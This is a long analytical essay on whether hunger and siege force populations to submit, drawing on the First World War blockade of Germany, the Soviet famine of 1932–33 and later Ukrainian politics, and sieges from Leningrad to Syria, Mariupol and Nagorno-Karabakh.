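| Summer 1918 | about 1,400 calories | Everyday Lives in War |

The first and last figures come from Everyday Lives in War's *Food and the First World War in Germany*, published by the University of Hertfordshire. The other two come originally from a British physiologist who wrote about Germany's food supply soon after the war. The two sources differ on when the ration reached 1,000 calories, but not on how low it fell. The German health authorities thought a healthy man needed 3,000 calories.

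Hardly anyone could live on the ration alone. The economic historian Avner Offer estimated that people got between a fifth and a third of their food illegally. If that share held when rations were lowest, people with a ration of 1,000 calories would have eaten 1,250 to 1,500 in total. *Food and Nutrition (Germany)* (Davis, 2014) reports that people in institutions, who had no access to the black market, sometimes starved to death. It also quotes a medical officer in Wiesbaden who found in April 1917 that healthy adults had often lost sixty pounds since the war began.

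Hunger was very unequal. Farmers ate from their own stocks, and the rich bought on the black market. By September 1918, meat on the black market in Berlin cost more than 25 marks for an amount that had cost just over one mark before the war. Soldiers had first claim on supplies. General Paul von Hindenburg, who took over the army's supreme command in 1916, wanted to distribute food according to people's contribution to the war, and declared that anyone who did not work should not eat.

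### Measuring the damage

The best physical evidence comes from schools. Cox (2013), in *War, Blockades, and Hunger*, analysed the heights and weights of German schoolchildren that doctors and teachers recorded between 1914 and 1924, with 1915 missing. The records cover about 590,000 measurements, averaged by age, sex and type of school. Because rich and poor children went to different schools, Cox could compare social classes as well as years.

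After allowing for age, sex, class and region, she found that children in 1918 were on average 1.8 centimetres shorter than children in 1914, and that in 1919 they weighed 0.57 kilograms less. The effects were small until 1916. Working-class children then lost the most. Their height for their age was lowest in 1918, when middle- and upper-class children had recovered slightly since 1917. After the blockade ended, poorer children recovered fastest, probably because foreign aid went mainly to them. By 1923, they were taller than poorer children had been before the war.

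These figures make it hard to dismiss German hunger as propaganda, but they are weaker evidence about its cause. Cox attributes the children's deprivation to the blockade, yet missing food would have affected their height in the same way whether it was blocked at sea, never planted or hoarded on farms.

Estimates of civilian deaths vary widely. In December 1918, the German health office attributed 762,796 deaths to the blockade. A 1928 German academic study counted 424,000 war-related civilian deaths over the age of one, plus 209,000 from influenza. The historian Jay Winter estimated about 300,000 deaths excluding influenza, and Howard estimated 474,085 including influenza, half of them after the armistice.

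The estimates of deaths differ partly because they cover different ages and periods, and because it is hard to know how many influenza victims would have survived if they had been better fed. The health office tried to exclude deaths from the epidemic by estimating the toll for the second half of 1918 from the first half. It also had a reason to blame the blockade for every excess death, since Germany was campaigning to have it lifted. By some calculations, civilian excess mortality was slightly higher in Britain, where people had enough to eat, than in Germany, so a wartime rise in deaths is not by itself a measure of hunger.

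### From food queues to revolution

Shortages became a political problem long before the Turnip Winter. By early 1915, parts of Germany had no potatoes. Women queued for hours for goods that often ran out before their turn, and police feared the constant unrest in the queues. Davis describes how officials responded with price limits, ration cards and, in 1916, a War Food Office. These measures led people to believe that the state owed them a fair share of food, but the state failed to provide it. By 1918, most people no longer believed the government's promises.

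Hungry Germans blamed others besides the British. City-dwellers blamed farmers, Bavarians blamed Prussians, and many people blamed Jews. Some did ask for peace. In August 1916, a group of soldiers' wives told the Hamburg Senate in a petition that "we don't want to starve any more", according to a booklet on wartime food by Basildon Heritage, a local history group in England.

In April 1917, a cut in the bread ration set off strikes by metalworkers in Berlin and other cities. The strikes worried the government, but according to *The British Blockade During World War I*, an article in a student journal, they did not affect soldiers at the front. That summer, sailors in the High Seas Fleet protested about rations much worse than their officers', and the navy executed two of the sailors. In January 1918, hundreds of thousands of workers in Berlin and elsewhere went on strike for democratic reform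 and peace without annexations, as well as better food. The authorities put factories under military control, sent some strikers to the front, and ended the strike within about a week.

Neither wave of strikes stopped the war. In spring 1918, the army launched its largest offensives in the west since 1914. They failed, the Allies counter-attacked, and on 29 September General Erich Ludendorff told the Kaiser that the front would soon collapse. The government asked for an armistice a few days later. Sailors refused to sail only at the end of October, when admirals ordered the fleet out for a last battle. Their mutiny spread from Kiel to the rest of the country, the monarchy fell on 9 November, and the armistice followed two days later.

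By then, Germany had been under blockade for four years and three months. Three years and eight months had passed since the ban on all trade, and well over a year since the Turnip Winter.

### Hunger or military defeat?

Vincent argued in *The politics of hunger* (1985) that prolonged hunger did as much as military setbacks to bring about the German collapse. Offer thought Germany produced most of what its war industries needed but failed to secure enough food. He also concluded that Germans were often hungry but did not starve. On his account, the shortage could wear down civilians and workers without killing them in huge numbers.

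Kramer's main objection is that food supplies were better in 1918, when the blockade was almost total, than in the previous year. He argues that civilian morale played no part in the high command's decision to end the war. The Allies won on the battlefield, and shortages of petrol, rubber and lubricants mattered more to the army than shortages of bread. In October 1918, Crown Prince Rupprecht of Bavaria, who commanded an army group, warned that the air force could be grounded within two months if Austria left the war and Romanian petrol stopped. In Pape's terms, the blockade did more through denial than through punishment.

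Kramer quotes Albrecht Philipp, a member of parliament who said in 1927 that food had not been bad enough to justify suddenly giving up the war. This evidence needs some caution, because Philipp belonged to the German National People's Party, which promoted the myth that an undefeated army had been betrayed at home. He therefore had a motive for saying that Germany could have gone on. The ration figures support him on the narrower point that people had more to eat in 1918 than the year before.

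The timing does not settle the question, though, because people may tolerate hunger while they expect to win but not once they expect to lose. Soldiers also learned of hunger at home through letters and leave, and complained that the state had broken an unwritten agreement to look after their families while they fought. It is hard to say how much this weakened the army's cohesion in 1918, because the men were also exhausted, outnumbered and losing.

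Davis's account explains better than either side why the regime fell so fast. In her account, Germans were angry less about scarcity itself than about seeing others escape it, and the government had promised fairness. Some said that people who obeyed the rationing rules belonged in "the nuthouse". Hunger had destroyed much of the government's authority before the defeat, and few people were willing to defend the government afterwards. But hunger did not force Germany to accept British terms while its army could still fight. Civilians also had no specific demand they could meet in return for food, and those who wanted peace could not make it themselves.

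### What the blockade obtained after the armistice

The armistice left the blockade in place, and under its terms the Allies were asked only to consider supplying food. Kramer says the Allies kept the blockade to make sure Germany could not resume the war, and Howard says they also wanted to suppress revolution in Germany and the former Austro-Hungarian Empire.

For the first time, the blockade became part of an explicit bargain. The Allies wanted temporary control of German merchant ships, partly to carry food to Germany. German negotiators refused from January to March 1919 because they feared that the Allies would keep the ships and leave Germany unable to pay for imports. Some German leaders wanted to delay food shipments because they feared the food might strengthen the left. Meanwhile, working-class families in the cities suffered famine conditions for months, although the German army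 held 1.5 million tons of food and Allied troops entering the Rhineland found the countryside well fed.

Facing the threat of food riots, Germany agreed on 14 March to hand over the fleet. By 28 June, when it signed the Treaty of Versailles, it had imported 346,029 tons of bread grain, flour and fodder. The Allies lifted the remaining restrictions in July.

The ships are the clearest example of what the Allies gained by threatening hunger. It is harder to argue that the blockade made Germany sign the treaty, because food had been arriving for three months by then and the Allies were threatening to invade a country that could no longer defend itself. In March, Churchill had told the House of Commons that Germany was "very near starvation" and that armies were ready to advance at short notice, and he gave both as reasons to settle quickly.

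### The second blockade, 1939–45

Hitler's government studied the first blockade closely. It tried to make Germany self-sufficient in food, developed synthetic rubber and fuel, and planned to dominate a larger area and take its resources. It introduced rationing on 24 August 1939, a week before it invaded Poland. Britain reimposed the blockade when the war began, but the Soviet Union supplied Germany overland until June 1941, and by then German armies controlled most of western Europe's farmland.

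In the Second World War, Germany shifted its food shortages onto the people it occupied. In planning papers from May 1941, German officials accepted that tens of millions of people in the Soviet Union would starve so that German soldiers and civilians could eat. Greece, which depended on imported grain, suffered famine in the winter of 1941–42 under Axis occupation, while the British blockade kept food ships out. In 1942 Britain agreed to let relief shipments through.

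Until the last months of the Second World War, German civilians ate much better than they had in 1917. They did not repeat the revolution of 1918, though a much more brutal police state would have made that difficult even if they had been hungry. The blockade made oil and some metals scarce, but Germany fought for more than five and a half years and surrendered only after Allied armies had overrun most of the country.

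## Did the Soviet famine of 1932–33 make peasants obey?

Unlike Germans in 1917, who could blame a foreign navy for at least part of their hunger, Soviet peasants in 1932–33 starved after their own government took their grain. The government demanded that they work on collective farms and deliver fixed amounts of grain to the state. Millions died, about 40 per cent of them in Ukraine, where people call the famine the Holodomor, or killing by starvation.

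The government wanted grain to feed the cities and pay for rapid industrialisation. During the civil war of 1918–22, the Bolsheviks (the Communists) had already seized whatever grain they considered surplus. Markevich, Naumenko and Qian (2024) recount in *The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932-33* that peasants responded by planting less. By 1921 they were sowing about 35 per cent less land than in 1916, and about five million people died in the famine that followed. Lenin abandoned the seizures and let peasants trade again.

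Stalin returned to compulsion in late 1929, forcing peasants to give up their own farms and join large collective ones. The government exiled about two million people as "kulaks", a label for well-off peasants that it also used against those who resisted. Many peasants slaughtered or neglected animals that no longer belonged to them, and between 1929 and 1932 horse numbers fell by 42 per cent and cattle numbers by 40 per cent.

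Revolts broke out in early 1930. On 2 March, Stalin published an article called "Dizzy with Success", which blamed local officials for going too far and softened the campaign. Peasants had now seen the state retreat twice in ten years, but the second retreat did not last. By summer 1932, more than 60 per cent of Soviet rural households lived on collective farms, and almost 70 per cent in Ukraine.

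### Taking grain from a failing harvest

The five-year plan of 1928 set targets for how much grain each province had to grow and deliver, on the assumption that harvests would rise quickly, but they fell. Because the government had exaggerated its published figures, Markevich and colleagues reconstructed Ukraine's harvests from formerly secret planning records.

| Harvest | Grain grown in Ukraine (million tons) | Taken by the state (million tons) | Share taken |
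|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 23.2 | 7.7 | 33 per cent |
| 1931 | 16.8 | 7.3 | 43 per cent |
| 1932 | 9.1 | 4.2 | 46 per cent |

The state took less grain in 1932 than in 1931, but the harvest had fallen even faster. Rural Ukrainians were left with about 1 kilogram of grain per person per day after the 1931 harvest and 0.5 kilograms after the 1932 harvest, including the seed for sowing. Soviet nutritional guidelines implied that they needed about 0.78 kilograms. Bad weather, pests and chaotic farm management reduced the 1932 harvest. So did hunger, because villagers left with too little grain in 1931 had eaten some of their seed.

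Stalin blamed the shortfall on sabotage. In May 1933 he wrote to the novelist Mikhail Sholokhov that peasants were waging a "silent war" against the state. Ukraine's Communist Party had already told its officials not to accept rain as an excuse. Markevich and colleagues suggest that the government may have been slow to reduce its demands because it distrusted local reports and could not easily tell a failed harvest from a hidden one.

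A decree of 7 August 1932 introduced the death penalty for stealing state or collective-farm property. Courts and the secret police passed more than 200,000 sentences under it in 1932 and 1933, usually of five to ten years in labour camps, according to *Stalin and the Soviet Famine of 1932–33 Revisited* (Ellman, 2007). Search parties went from house to house taking grain, other food, livestock and seed. Officials blacklisted villages that missed their quotas, cutting them off from food purchases, credit and advances of grain, and added the shortfall to the next year's quota.

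The government made it almost impossible for peasants to leave. It introduced internal passports and residence permits, and on 22 January 1933 it banned migration out of Ukraine and the North Caucasus, a grain region in southern Russia where many Ukrainians lived. By 20 March, the authorities had caught 225,000 people and sent 87 per cent of them home. Ellman thinks the ban may have caused 150,000 deaths.

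The punishments amounted to selective supply, but by village rather than by person, so a household that had handed over its grain could still starve because its neighbours had not. Complying also contributed to the hunger, because the state was demanding the food people needed to survive. The policeman in Schelling's example eases his hold when the prisoner walks, but a village that delivered its full quota might have nothing left to eat. Moscow did reduce Ukraine's quota in August, October and January, by about 2 million tons in all, but by the last cut many villages had little grain left.

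### How many people died

Estimates of deaths across the whole Soviet Union range from 5 million to 10.8 million. For Ukraine they range from 2.6 million to 3.9 million, and another 1 to 1.5 million people died in Kazakhstan. The estimates differ partly because officials failed to register many deaths, especially of infants.

About 60 of every 1,000 people in Ukraine died in 1933, compared with 18 in a normal year. In Russia and Belarus the rate rose from 22 to about 30. Ukraine received 176,200 tons of food aid, or about 15 grams per person per day. Stalin did not acknowledge the famine or accept American help, whereas Lenin's government had done both during the famine of 1921.

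### Did Stalin mean to starve them?

Robert Conquest's *The Harvest of Sorrow* (1986) makes the best-known case that Stalin organised the famine as a conscious act of genocide against Ukrainians, a thesis that a London Review of Books review describes as controversial. Anne Applebaum's *Red Famine* (2017) also treats the famine as an attack by the Soviet state on Ukraine. The historian Mark Tauger instead emphasises bad weather and crop disease, and argues that there was no policy against Ukrainians as such.

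Davies and Wheatcroft (2006), in *Stalin and the Soviet Famine of 1932-33*, blame the famine on brutal and badly mistaken policies and on the weather. They found no order to starve anyone, even in the leaders' most secret letters. The government cut grain exports from 4.8 million tons to 1.8 million, although it had planned to export 6.2 million. Bread rations in the towns also fell. Between February and July 1933 the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, issued 35 secret decisions sending small amounts of food to the countryside. Davies and Wheatcroft see these as signs of a government that faced a real shortage and did too little about it.

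They also quote a letter Conquest sent them in 2003. He wrote that he did not believe Stalin had purposely inflicted the famine, but that Stalin could have prevented it and had put "Soviet interest" ahead of feeding the starving, "thus consciously abetting it". Wheatcroft recalled on the World Socialist Web Site (2023) that Conquest had promised their book a good review if they corrected their account of his opinion. The letter brings the two sides much closer on whether Stalin planned the famine, but not on how much he was to blame for it.

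Ellman thinks Stalin intended some of the deaths. He accepts that two good harvests would have prevented the famine almost everywhere, and that Stalin needed most peasants alive. But he argues that Stalin was willing to let "counter-revolutionaries" and "idlers" starve. In February 1933, Stalin publicly repeated the slogan that those who do not work shall not eat, and some local officials took it as permission to let people die. Ellman also points out that courts can infer intent when someone foresees that an action will naturally cause death. By that standard, exporting grain and turning back starving people would show intent, whatever their main purpose.

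In March 1933 Stanisław Kosior, the party leader in Ukraine, told Stalin that hunger had "not yet taught many collective farmers good sense". Ellman takes this as proof that leaders saw hunger as a useful lesson. Davies and Wheatcroft reply that the letter ended with an urgent request for grain, which would be odd if Kosior knew that Stalin favoured starvation. A more chilling remark, that it "took a famine to show them who is master here", is much weaker evidence. A defector attributed it to another Ukrainian party leader in a memoir written from memory 12 years later, and Ellman himself doubts it.

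Because nobody recorded deaths by ethnicity, Markevich and colleagues compared 19 provinces of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus that had different shares of ethnic Ukrainians before the famine. Among provinces with similar harvests and levels of urbanisation, those with more Ukrainians had more deaths in 1933. An entirely Ukrainian province would have had 51 more deaths per 1,000 people than a similar province with no Ukrainians. The pattern also held outside Ukraine and between districts within the same province. It did not hold for other minorities, or in the famine of 1892 under the tsars.

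The state took up to 18 percentage points more of the harvest from provinces with more Ukrainians. Markevich and colleagues calculate that famine deaths would have been 77 per cent lower across the three republics, and 92 per cent lower in Ukraine, if Ukrainians had died at the same rate as everyone else. Unequal grain collection explains about half of this effect.

These results are hard to reconcile with the view that Ukrainians died in greater numbers only because they lived where the crops failed. They do not show that Stalin planned the deaths, and Markevich and colleagues leave open when the regime decided to let people die. Their claim that Ukraine grew enough to feed itself rests on a narrow margin. Sharing the 1932 harvest among everyone would have provided 0.79 kilograms per person a day, against a guideline of 0.78, before losses in storage and transport. However, the guideline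 allowed for heavy labour, and people can survive on less.

People's later behavior depended less on what Stalin intended than on what they believed he intended. In July 1932, an official was already reporting that villagers said Moscow had taken the grain.

### What survivors did when Moscow was strong, and when it was weak

The best evidence on whether the famine made peasants obey comes from the eight decades after it. Rozenas and Zhukov (2019), in *Mass Repression and Political Loyalty*, compared 386 districts of Soviet Ukraine, excluding Crimea and the western regions that the Soviet Union annexed after 1939. They argue that such a famine makes people resent the government but also teaches them what it is willing to do to them, so they hide their resentment while the government can punish them and act on it when the government cannot.

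Officials may have treated some districts more harshly because they were already rebellious, so comparing hard-hit districts with others could be misleading. Rozenas and Zhukov therefore predicted famine deaths from the weather, using an index of how far each month's temperature and rainfall in 1931 and 1932 departed from what was usual in each district. They then tested whether districts with more predicted deaths differed in their later politics. Because peasants' politics could not affect the weather, this method should isolate the effect of the famine, provided that the weather influenced later politics only through the famine.

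The table shows how doubling the famine death rate affected five outcomes. The effects are in standard deviations, which measure how much districts typically differ from the average. Positive numbers mean more opposition to Moscow.

| Outcome | Could Moscow punish opposition? | Effect using the weather | Effect by simple comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity of pro-Soviet partisan camps, 1941–44 | Mostly not | +0.77 | +0.35 |
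| Votes against the official candidate, 1946–58 | Yes | −0.45 | −0.44 |
| Anti-Soviet protests, 1987–91 | Mostly not | +0.45 | +0.07 |
| Votes against pro-Russian parties and candidates, 2002–14 | No | +0.36 | +0.19 |
| Protests under the pro-Russian president Viktor Yanukovych, 2009–13 | No | +0.50 | +0.05 |

The hardest-hit districts supported the partisans less than other districts did during the German occupation of Ukraine. After the war, they cast fewer votes against Soviet candidates. Once Soviet power weakened, they protested more, and in independent Ukraine they voted more heavily against parties close to Moscow.

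Changes within each period support the same explanation. Opposition to the partisans in hard-hit districts was strongest in 1941, weakened as the war went on, and had reversed by 1944, after Soviet victories at Stalingrad and Kursk made it clear that the secret police were coming back. The famine's effect on protests peaked in the winter of 1989–90, when the share of protests with arrests fell from 14 per cent in August to 2 per cent in January. The effect weakened late in 1990, when arrests rose again.

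In 2017, researchers interviewed 1,246 people in eastern Ukraine, where Russian-backed separatists had seized territory three years earlier. People who said they had lost relatives in the famine opposed pro-Russian forces more strongly than others did, by 0.38 points on a five-point scale. The difference disappeared in places the separatists had held for 90 days, the longest period in the survey. Fear seems to have stopped these people from expressing their extra opposition without turning them into supporters.

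### Weak points in the study

The protest results depend almost entirely on the weather method. Simple comparisons show no clear effect of the famine on protests in either period. Rozenas and Zhukov suggest that an unmeasured factor may be hiding the effect, but they concede that the weather may instead have influenced protests in some way other than through the famine. They checked this in western Ukraine, which had a similar climate but no famine in 1933. Bad weather there did not predict later politics in the same way, which is reassuring, though the region had a very different history.

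The weather index is also only moderately good at predicting deaths. It scores between 11.7 and 13.5 on a common statistical test where the usual minimum is 10. Rozenas and Zhukov chose the measures that best matched the deaths from a set of 48 monthly measures, which can make a link look stronger than it is. Two other ways of choosing the measures gave similar results.

Another difficulty is that Markevich and colleagues found no link between famine deaths and the harvests that weather and geography would predict. They compared large provinces across three republics, while Rozenas and Zhukov compared districts within Ukraine, so both findings could be right. Even so, the result casts some doubt on Rozenas and Zhukov's method, which relies on bad weather having led to deaths.

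The partisan measure also has problems. A district that had lost many people might have had little food or shelter to offer partisans, whatever its residents thought of them. By 1944 the front was moving west, so the location of camps may have depended on where the Germans still were. Elections under Stalin and his successor offered a single candidate and little secrecy, so the votes are evidence of public submission but almost none of private opinion. That suits the argument, but it leaves only one very narrow kind of behaviour as evidence for the only period when Moscow's threat was consistently strong.

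The hardest-hit districts also had more searches, beatings and arrests, so the study measures the effect of the whole campaign. It cannot show that hunger alone would have produced the same obedience.

These objections cast doubt on the exact sizes of the effects. They cast less doubt on the reversals, because an explanation based on a fixed difference between districts would have to account for why the same places became more compliant by 1944, more defiant in the late 1980s, and temporarily less defiant when arrests increased. Rozenas and Zhukov tested whether changes in ethnic make-up or Soviet propaganda could explain the pattern and found no evidence for either.

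### What the state gained and lost

In the short run, the campaign did not bring in more grain. The state used a great deal of force to collect 18.5 million tons from the 1932 harvest, against an original plan of 23.5 million. But it kept the collective farms and did not retreat as it had in 1921 and 1930. In May 1933 the Politburo ended mass deportations of peasants, citing a "new favourable situation in the countryside". Visitors to Ukrainian villages soon after the famine were surprised at how supportive of the regime people seemed.

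It is uncertain how much of this submission was due to hunger. The state had already exiled many of the people most likely to lead a revolt, and starving people seldom have the strength to rebel. In March 1933 Kosior complained that the worst-hit areas were badly prepared for sowing, so the famine had not yet produced the work the state wanted.

The damage to farming lasted for years. Grain production in the more heavily Ukrainian provinces stayed below that of other provinces for four years and recovered by 1936. The rural population had still not recovered by 1939. Moscow sent these provinces extra tractors, apparently to make up for the lost workers.

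The state also lost support when Germany invaded in 1941. One woman remembered being happy to see the Germans arrive, because she thought they would save her people from the Communists who had "starved us". Rozenas and Zhukov examined the records of more than a million Red Army soldiers born in Soviet Ukraine. Those from districts hit hard by the famine were more likely to desert, defect, be captured or go missing, and less likely to be killed or wounded. These results are weaker evidence than the rest, because they barely meet the loosest standard commonly used for statistical significance, and many captured soldiers had no choice.

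## Why do some besieged places surrender while others hold out?

Soviet peasants had few weapons and nobody who could bargain for them, but a besieged town usually has soldiers and leaders, so it can hold out, negotiate or surrender as a group. Sieges are still common. According to research cited by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC 2024), there have been more than 60 urban sieges since the early 1990s. The table compares nine sieges and blockades since 1941.

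| Place | Length | Food | Would the besieger accept a surrender? | Outside relief | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leningrad, 1941–44 | 872 days | As little as 125 grams of bread a day | No | Boats and trucks across a lake | Red Army lifted the siege |
| Sarajevo, 1992–96 | Nearly 4 years | Short, but few starved | Yes | UN airlift | Air strikes and a peace deal ended it |
| Daraya, 2012–16 | 3 years 9 months | Often one meal a day | Yes, in the end only if everyone left | Smuggling until February 2016 | Surrendered under heavy bombing |
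| Eastern Ghouta, 2013–18 | 5 years | Severe shortages | Yes, if fighters left or submitted | Smuggling, a few convoys | Surrendered after a two-month assault |
| Madaya, 2015–17 | 21 months | Some people starved to death | Yes, if fighters left | A few convoys | Exchange of besieged populations |
| Mariupol, 2022 | 85 days | Stocks ran out, with little water or power | Yes | Almost none | Captured |
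| Nagorno-Karabakh, 2022–23 | 9 months | Severe shortages from June 2023 | Yes | Red Cross and Russian convoys until June 2023 | Defeated in a day |
| El Fasher, 2024–25 | About 18 months | Famine | Yes, but at great risk to those inside | Very little | Captured |
| Gaza, total blockade of 2025 | 11 weeks | Stocks from a ceasefire, then severe hunger | Yes, if Hamas accepted Israel's terms | None | Israel let in some aid without a deal |

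None of these places fell to hunger alone. The two cities that held out had a supply route that the besiegers could not keep closed, and an outside force eventually drove the besiegers back. Most of the others fell to an assault or surrendered under bombing, often after hunger had weakened them. Nine cases are too few to establish a rule, and famous sieges overrepresent places that resisted.

### Leningrad

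German forces cut the last land route to Leningrad, now St Petersburg, on 8 September 1941, when about 2.5 million civilians were still in the city. Andrews writes on History.com that officials had been dangerously negligent about stockpiling food.

Kochina's *Blockade Diary* is a resident's record of the cuts. On 13 November the daily bread ration fell to about 300 grams for workers and 150 grams for clerks, dependants and children. A week later it fell again, to 250 and 125 grams. The smaller ration would have provided only about 300 calories even if the bread had been good, and bakers were mixing in cellulose and other fillers. People made soup out of yeast and boiled soil from around burned warehouses to extract the charred sugar.

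According to History Learning Site, 11,000 people starved to death in November. City records put the toll at about 53,000 in December and nearly 200,000 in January and February together.

Lake Ladoga, east of Leningrad, was the only way in. Barges carried food across it until it froze, and trucks began driving over the ice on 22 November. The first loads were small, but on Christmas Day the city raised the bread ration to 350 grams for workers and 200 grams for everyone else. Deaths kept rising for weeks, because the extra bread came too late for people already badly starved. By April the trucks had brought in roughly 360,000 tons of supplies and taken out about half a million people, which left fewer to feed. The Red Army opened a narrow land corridor in January 1943 and lifted the siege a year later. World History Encyclopedia's *Siege of Leningrad* puts civilian deaths at one million.

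The siege of Leningrad is evidence of how much hunger a city can survive, but it cannot show whether hunger would have made the city comply, because the Germans were not offering food in exchange for obedience. In October 1941 the German high command passed on Hitler's decision that the army must not accept a surrender, even if the city offered one, because Germany did not want to feed the population.

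### Sarajevo

The Bosnian Serb forces that surrounded Sarajevo in spring 1992 demanded that the Bosnian government accept the division of the country and its capital. Their siege lasted until February 1996, longer than Leningrad's, but hunger never made the government accept those terms.

Sarajevo held out in large part because food kept arriving. From July 1992 to January 1996 the United Nations flew in about 160,000 tons of aid. Spread evenly among some 350,000 residents, that was about 350 grams a day each, nearly three times the smallest bread ration in Leningrad. The besiegers repeatedly forced the flights to stop, but road convoys and a tunnel under the airport brought in more. More than 11,000 people died, most of them killed by shells and snipers.

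The siege of Sarajevo ended after NATO bombed Bosnian Serb positions in August and September 1995 and the two sides signed a peace agreement that December. A United Nations court later convicted the Bosnian Serb commander Dragomir Milošević of crimes during the siege. Bakos Blumenthal and Lauriot Prevost (2026) point out in *Starved into Submission* that his judges called it a siege because the campaign denied civilians regular supplies and the freedom to leave, even though food still reached the city.

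### Starve or surrender in Syria

The Syrian government used sieges more systematically than any other government in recent wars. By 2012 it had lost control of many towns and suburbs and had too few troops to retake them all. A United Nations commission of inquiry described the usual steps. Government forces surrounded an area, put checkpoints on every road, and stopped food and medical supplies, and sometimes water and electricity. They shelled and bombed the people inside, and arrested those who tried to leave for treatment or smuggle supplies in.

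The monitoring project Siege Watch estimated that 1.45 million people in Syria lived under long sieges between late 2015 and 2018, and about another million in places that were partly or briefly besieged. *Out of Sight, Out of Mind* (Szybala, 2019), the project's final report, put the total at more than a tenth of the country's population. The United Nations' counts were much lower. At the end of 2015 it recognised fewer than 400,000 besieged people in 15 communities, while Siege Watch counted nearly 1.1 million in almost 50. Both used the same definition, but the United Nations applied it unevenly. For a year it left out the town of Hazzeh, although it listed all the places around it as besieged.

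In August 2012, an attack on Daraya, a suburb of Damascus, killed hundreds of civilians and drove most people out. The Syrian government besieged the town that November. About 7,000 people remained. Amnesty International's *We Leave or We Die* (2017), based partly on interviews with 29 former residents, describes how a local council collected food from abandoned homes and shops and ran a shared kitchen. As supplies ran down, the kitchen had only 50 kilograms of rice a day for the whole town.

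A truce in the adjoining town of Moadamiya helped Daraya hold out. After fighters there made a deal with the government in December 2013, people began smuggling food from Moadamiya into Daraya and selling it at a premium. In early 2016 government troops cut the two towns off from each other. By April, rice in Daraya cost 36 times as much as in central Damascus. Shortly before the siege ended, a kilogram of sugar cost 50,000 Syrian pounds, while one couple who worked as helpers at a school earned 30,000 pounds a month between them.

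Talks had started in 2014, but the two sides could not agree. The army wanted control of the town and, reportedly, most of the fighters' weapons. Daraya's representatives wanted the army to withdraw to the outskirts and release about 300 prisoners. One negotiator said the army would attack the day after each new offer to make people plead for a settlement.

Losing the route through Moadamiya persuaded the leaders to accept the government's terms, including the departure of some fighters, and in May 2016 they asked for a meeting. The army resumed bombing instead. In August its attacks, which appear to have used incendiary weapons, burned down the last hospital. A state television presenter then delivered the only offer, that everyone leave within days. Daraya's negotiators asked that civilians be allowed to stay, and then for a written agreement, and got neither. On 26 and 27 August buses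 took away the remaining people, about 2,500 by the former residents' estimate.

Hunger therefore did produce an offer to comply, about three years after the siege began and only once the army had closed the smuggling route. By then the government wanted the town empty, and it used bombing to empty it.

The Syrian government and its allies besieged Madaya, a town in the mountains near Lebanon, in July 2015. Rebel groups had already surrounded Kefraya and Foua, two towns in the north that supported the government. When rebels shelled Foua, the snipers around Madaya fired on the town. Each side was starving people the other wanted to save, so neither could demand a surrender without giving something up. Under a deal brokered by Iran and Qatar, fighters left Madaya in April 2017 while people left Kefraya and Foua. A car bomb hit the convoy from the northern towns and killed 125 people, 67 of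 them children.

Eastern Ghouta, a belt of towns and farmland outside Damascus, was much larger, with about 400,000 people. The government encircled it in 2013. Residents grew food and dug supply tunnels, and businessmen close to the army profited from goods passing through its checkpoints. This trade kept people inside alive, but it also gave the merchants and soldiers a reason to keep the siege going. According to Szybala, some besieged communities became more resilient over time as residents learned to extract fuel from plastic and make basic medical supplies.

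The area still had not surrendered after nearly five years. In February 2018 government forces, with Russian air support, began an intense bombardment and ground offensive, and by 14 April they had taken it all. The UN Human Rights Council (2018) reported that about 140,000 people had been displaced, of whom up to 50,000 went to opposition areas in the north under evacuation deals.

### Hunger or bombs?

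The same contrast appears across Syria. Before Russia entered the war in September 2015, the government mostly besieged towns and waited. Some gave in, including the Old City of Homs, which surrendered in 2014 after about two years, but most held out. Between August 2016 and May 2018, with Russian air support, the government retook every area it had besieged. Szybala calls this a shift from "surrender or starve" to "surrender or die".

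The government bombed Daraya heavily, but after each large offensive, several smaller places surrendered under much less force because officials had told them they would be next. Some had lived under truces for years. These surrenders come closest to Schelling's idea of a threat that works without being carried out, though the threat was more of destruction than of hunger.

The sequence suggests that bombing decided when the towns gave in. It is harder to say how long they would have resisted the bombing if they had been well fed, since the sieges had drained them for years. Siege Watch could not separate the effects of siege and bombing. Muhajja was the only town in the government sieges it monitored where government forces neither attacked nor deported the population.

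People in government-held Deir Ezzor, by contrast, had a source of supplies and a friendly army that might reach them, as people in Leningrad did. The armed group Islamic State besieged them, and about 93,500 were still trapped in August 2017, according to the United Nations. Aircraft had been dropping food there since April 2016, and the Syrian army broke through in September 2017.

### Surrendering without trust

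Assurance seems to have been weak in all the Syrian towns. Amnesty International interviewed a man who left al-Waer, a district of Homs, because people who had signed earlier settlements were still missing. "The regime has no credibility," he said. The eastern Aleppo agreement of December 2016 did not order civilians to leave, but most of the roughly 37,000 still there chose to.

People in besieged parts of Syria surrendered despite distrusting the government because the deals let them move to territory it did not control. They had to trust it only for a bus journey, not for the years they would have spent under its rule if they had stayed. Even the journey was dangerous, and pro-government forces shot at evacuees from Aleppo. Some people who left Daraya for a government shelter passed a security check but were later arrested at checkpoints. A controller whose promises nobody believes may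 still get people to leave, but it will find it much harder to get them to stay and work.

### Mariupol, Nagorno-Karabakh and El Fasher

Russian forces attacked Mariupol, a Ukrainian port of nearly half a million people, on 24 February 2022. Within a week they had destroyed all 15 of its electricity connections. Khan explains in *Applying a Systems Lens to Starvation as a Method of Warfare* that the city's water pumps and heating needed electricity, so both failed while temperatures fell as low as −12°C. Residents melted snow to drink and burned furniture to cook. Russian forces also blocked aid convoys and bombed a theatre where people were sheltering and sharing food.

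Bakos Blumenthal and Lauriot Prevost work for Global Rights Compliance, a legal organisation that found reasonable grounds to believe Russia had starved civilians to speed up the capture of Mariupol. They say that in the final stage, at the Azovstal steelworks, Russia relied on denying people the means to survive rather than on storming the position. Putin ordered his troops in April to seal off the plant instead of storming it, but they kept bombing it and fought their way inside in May. The garrison surrendered that month, when no Ukrainian army could reach it. Isolation mattered a great deal in that surrender, but Russia had already taken most of the city in street fighting.

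Azerbaijan's blockade of Nagorno-Karabakh, an ethnic Armenian region inside its recognised borders, lasted longer and involved much less fighting. In December 2022 Azerbaijani protesters blocked the only road to Armenia, and Azerbaijan later set up a checkpoint there. Russian peacekeepers and the Red Cross brought in supplies until June 2023, when Azerbaijan stopped almost everything. In September the region's Armenian authorities made a real concession by accepting aid through Azerbaijani territory, which they had previously refused, but they did not accept Azerbaijani rule. Azerbaijan attacked on 19 September, and the authorities agreed to disarm the next day. More than 100,000 people, almost the whole population, fled to Armenia. Shortages may have weakened the defence, but the defenders were also heavily outnumbered and the Russian peacekeepers did not fight for them.

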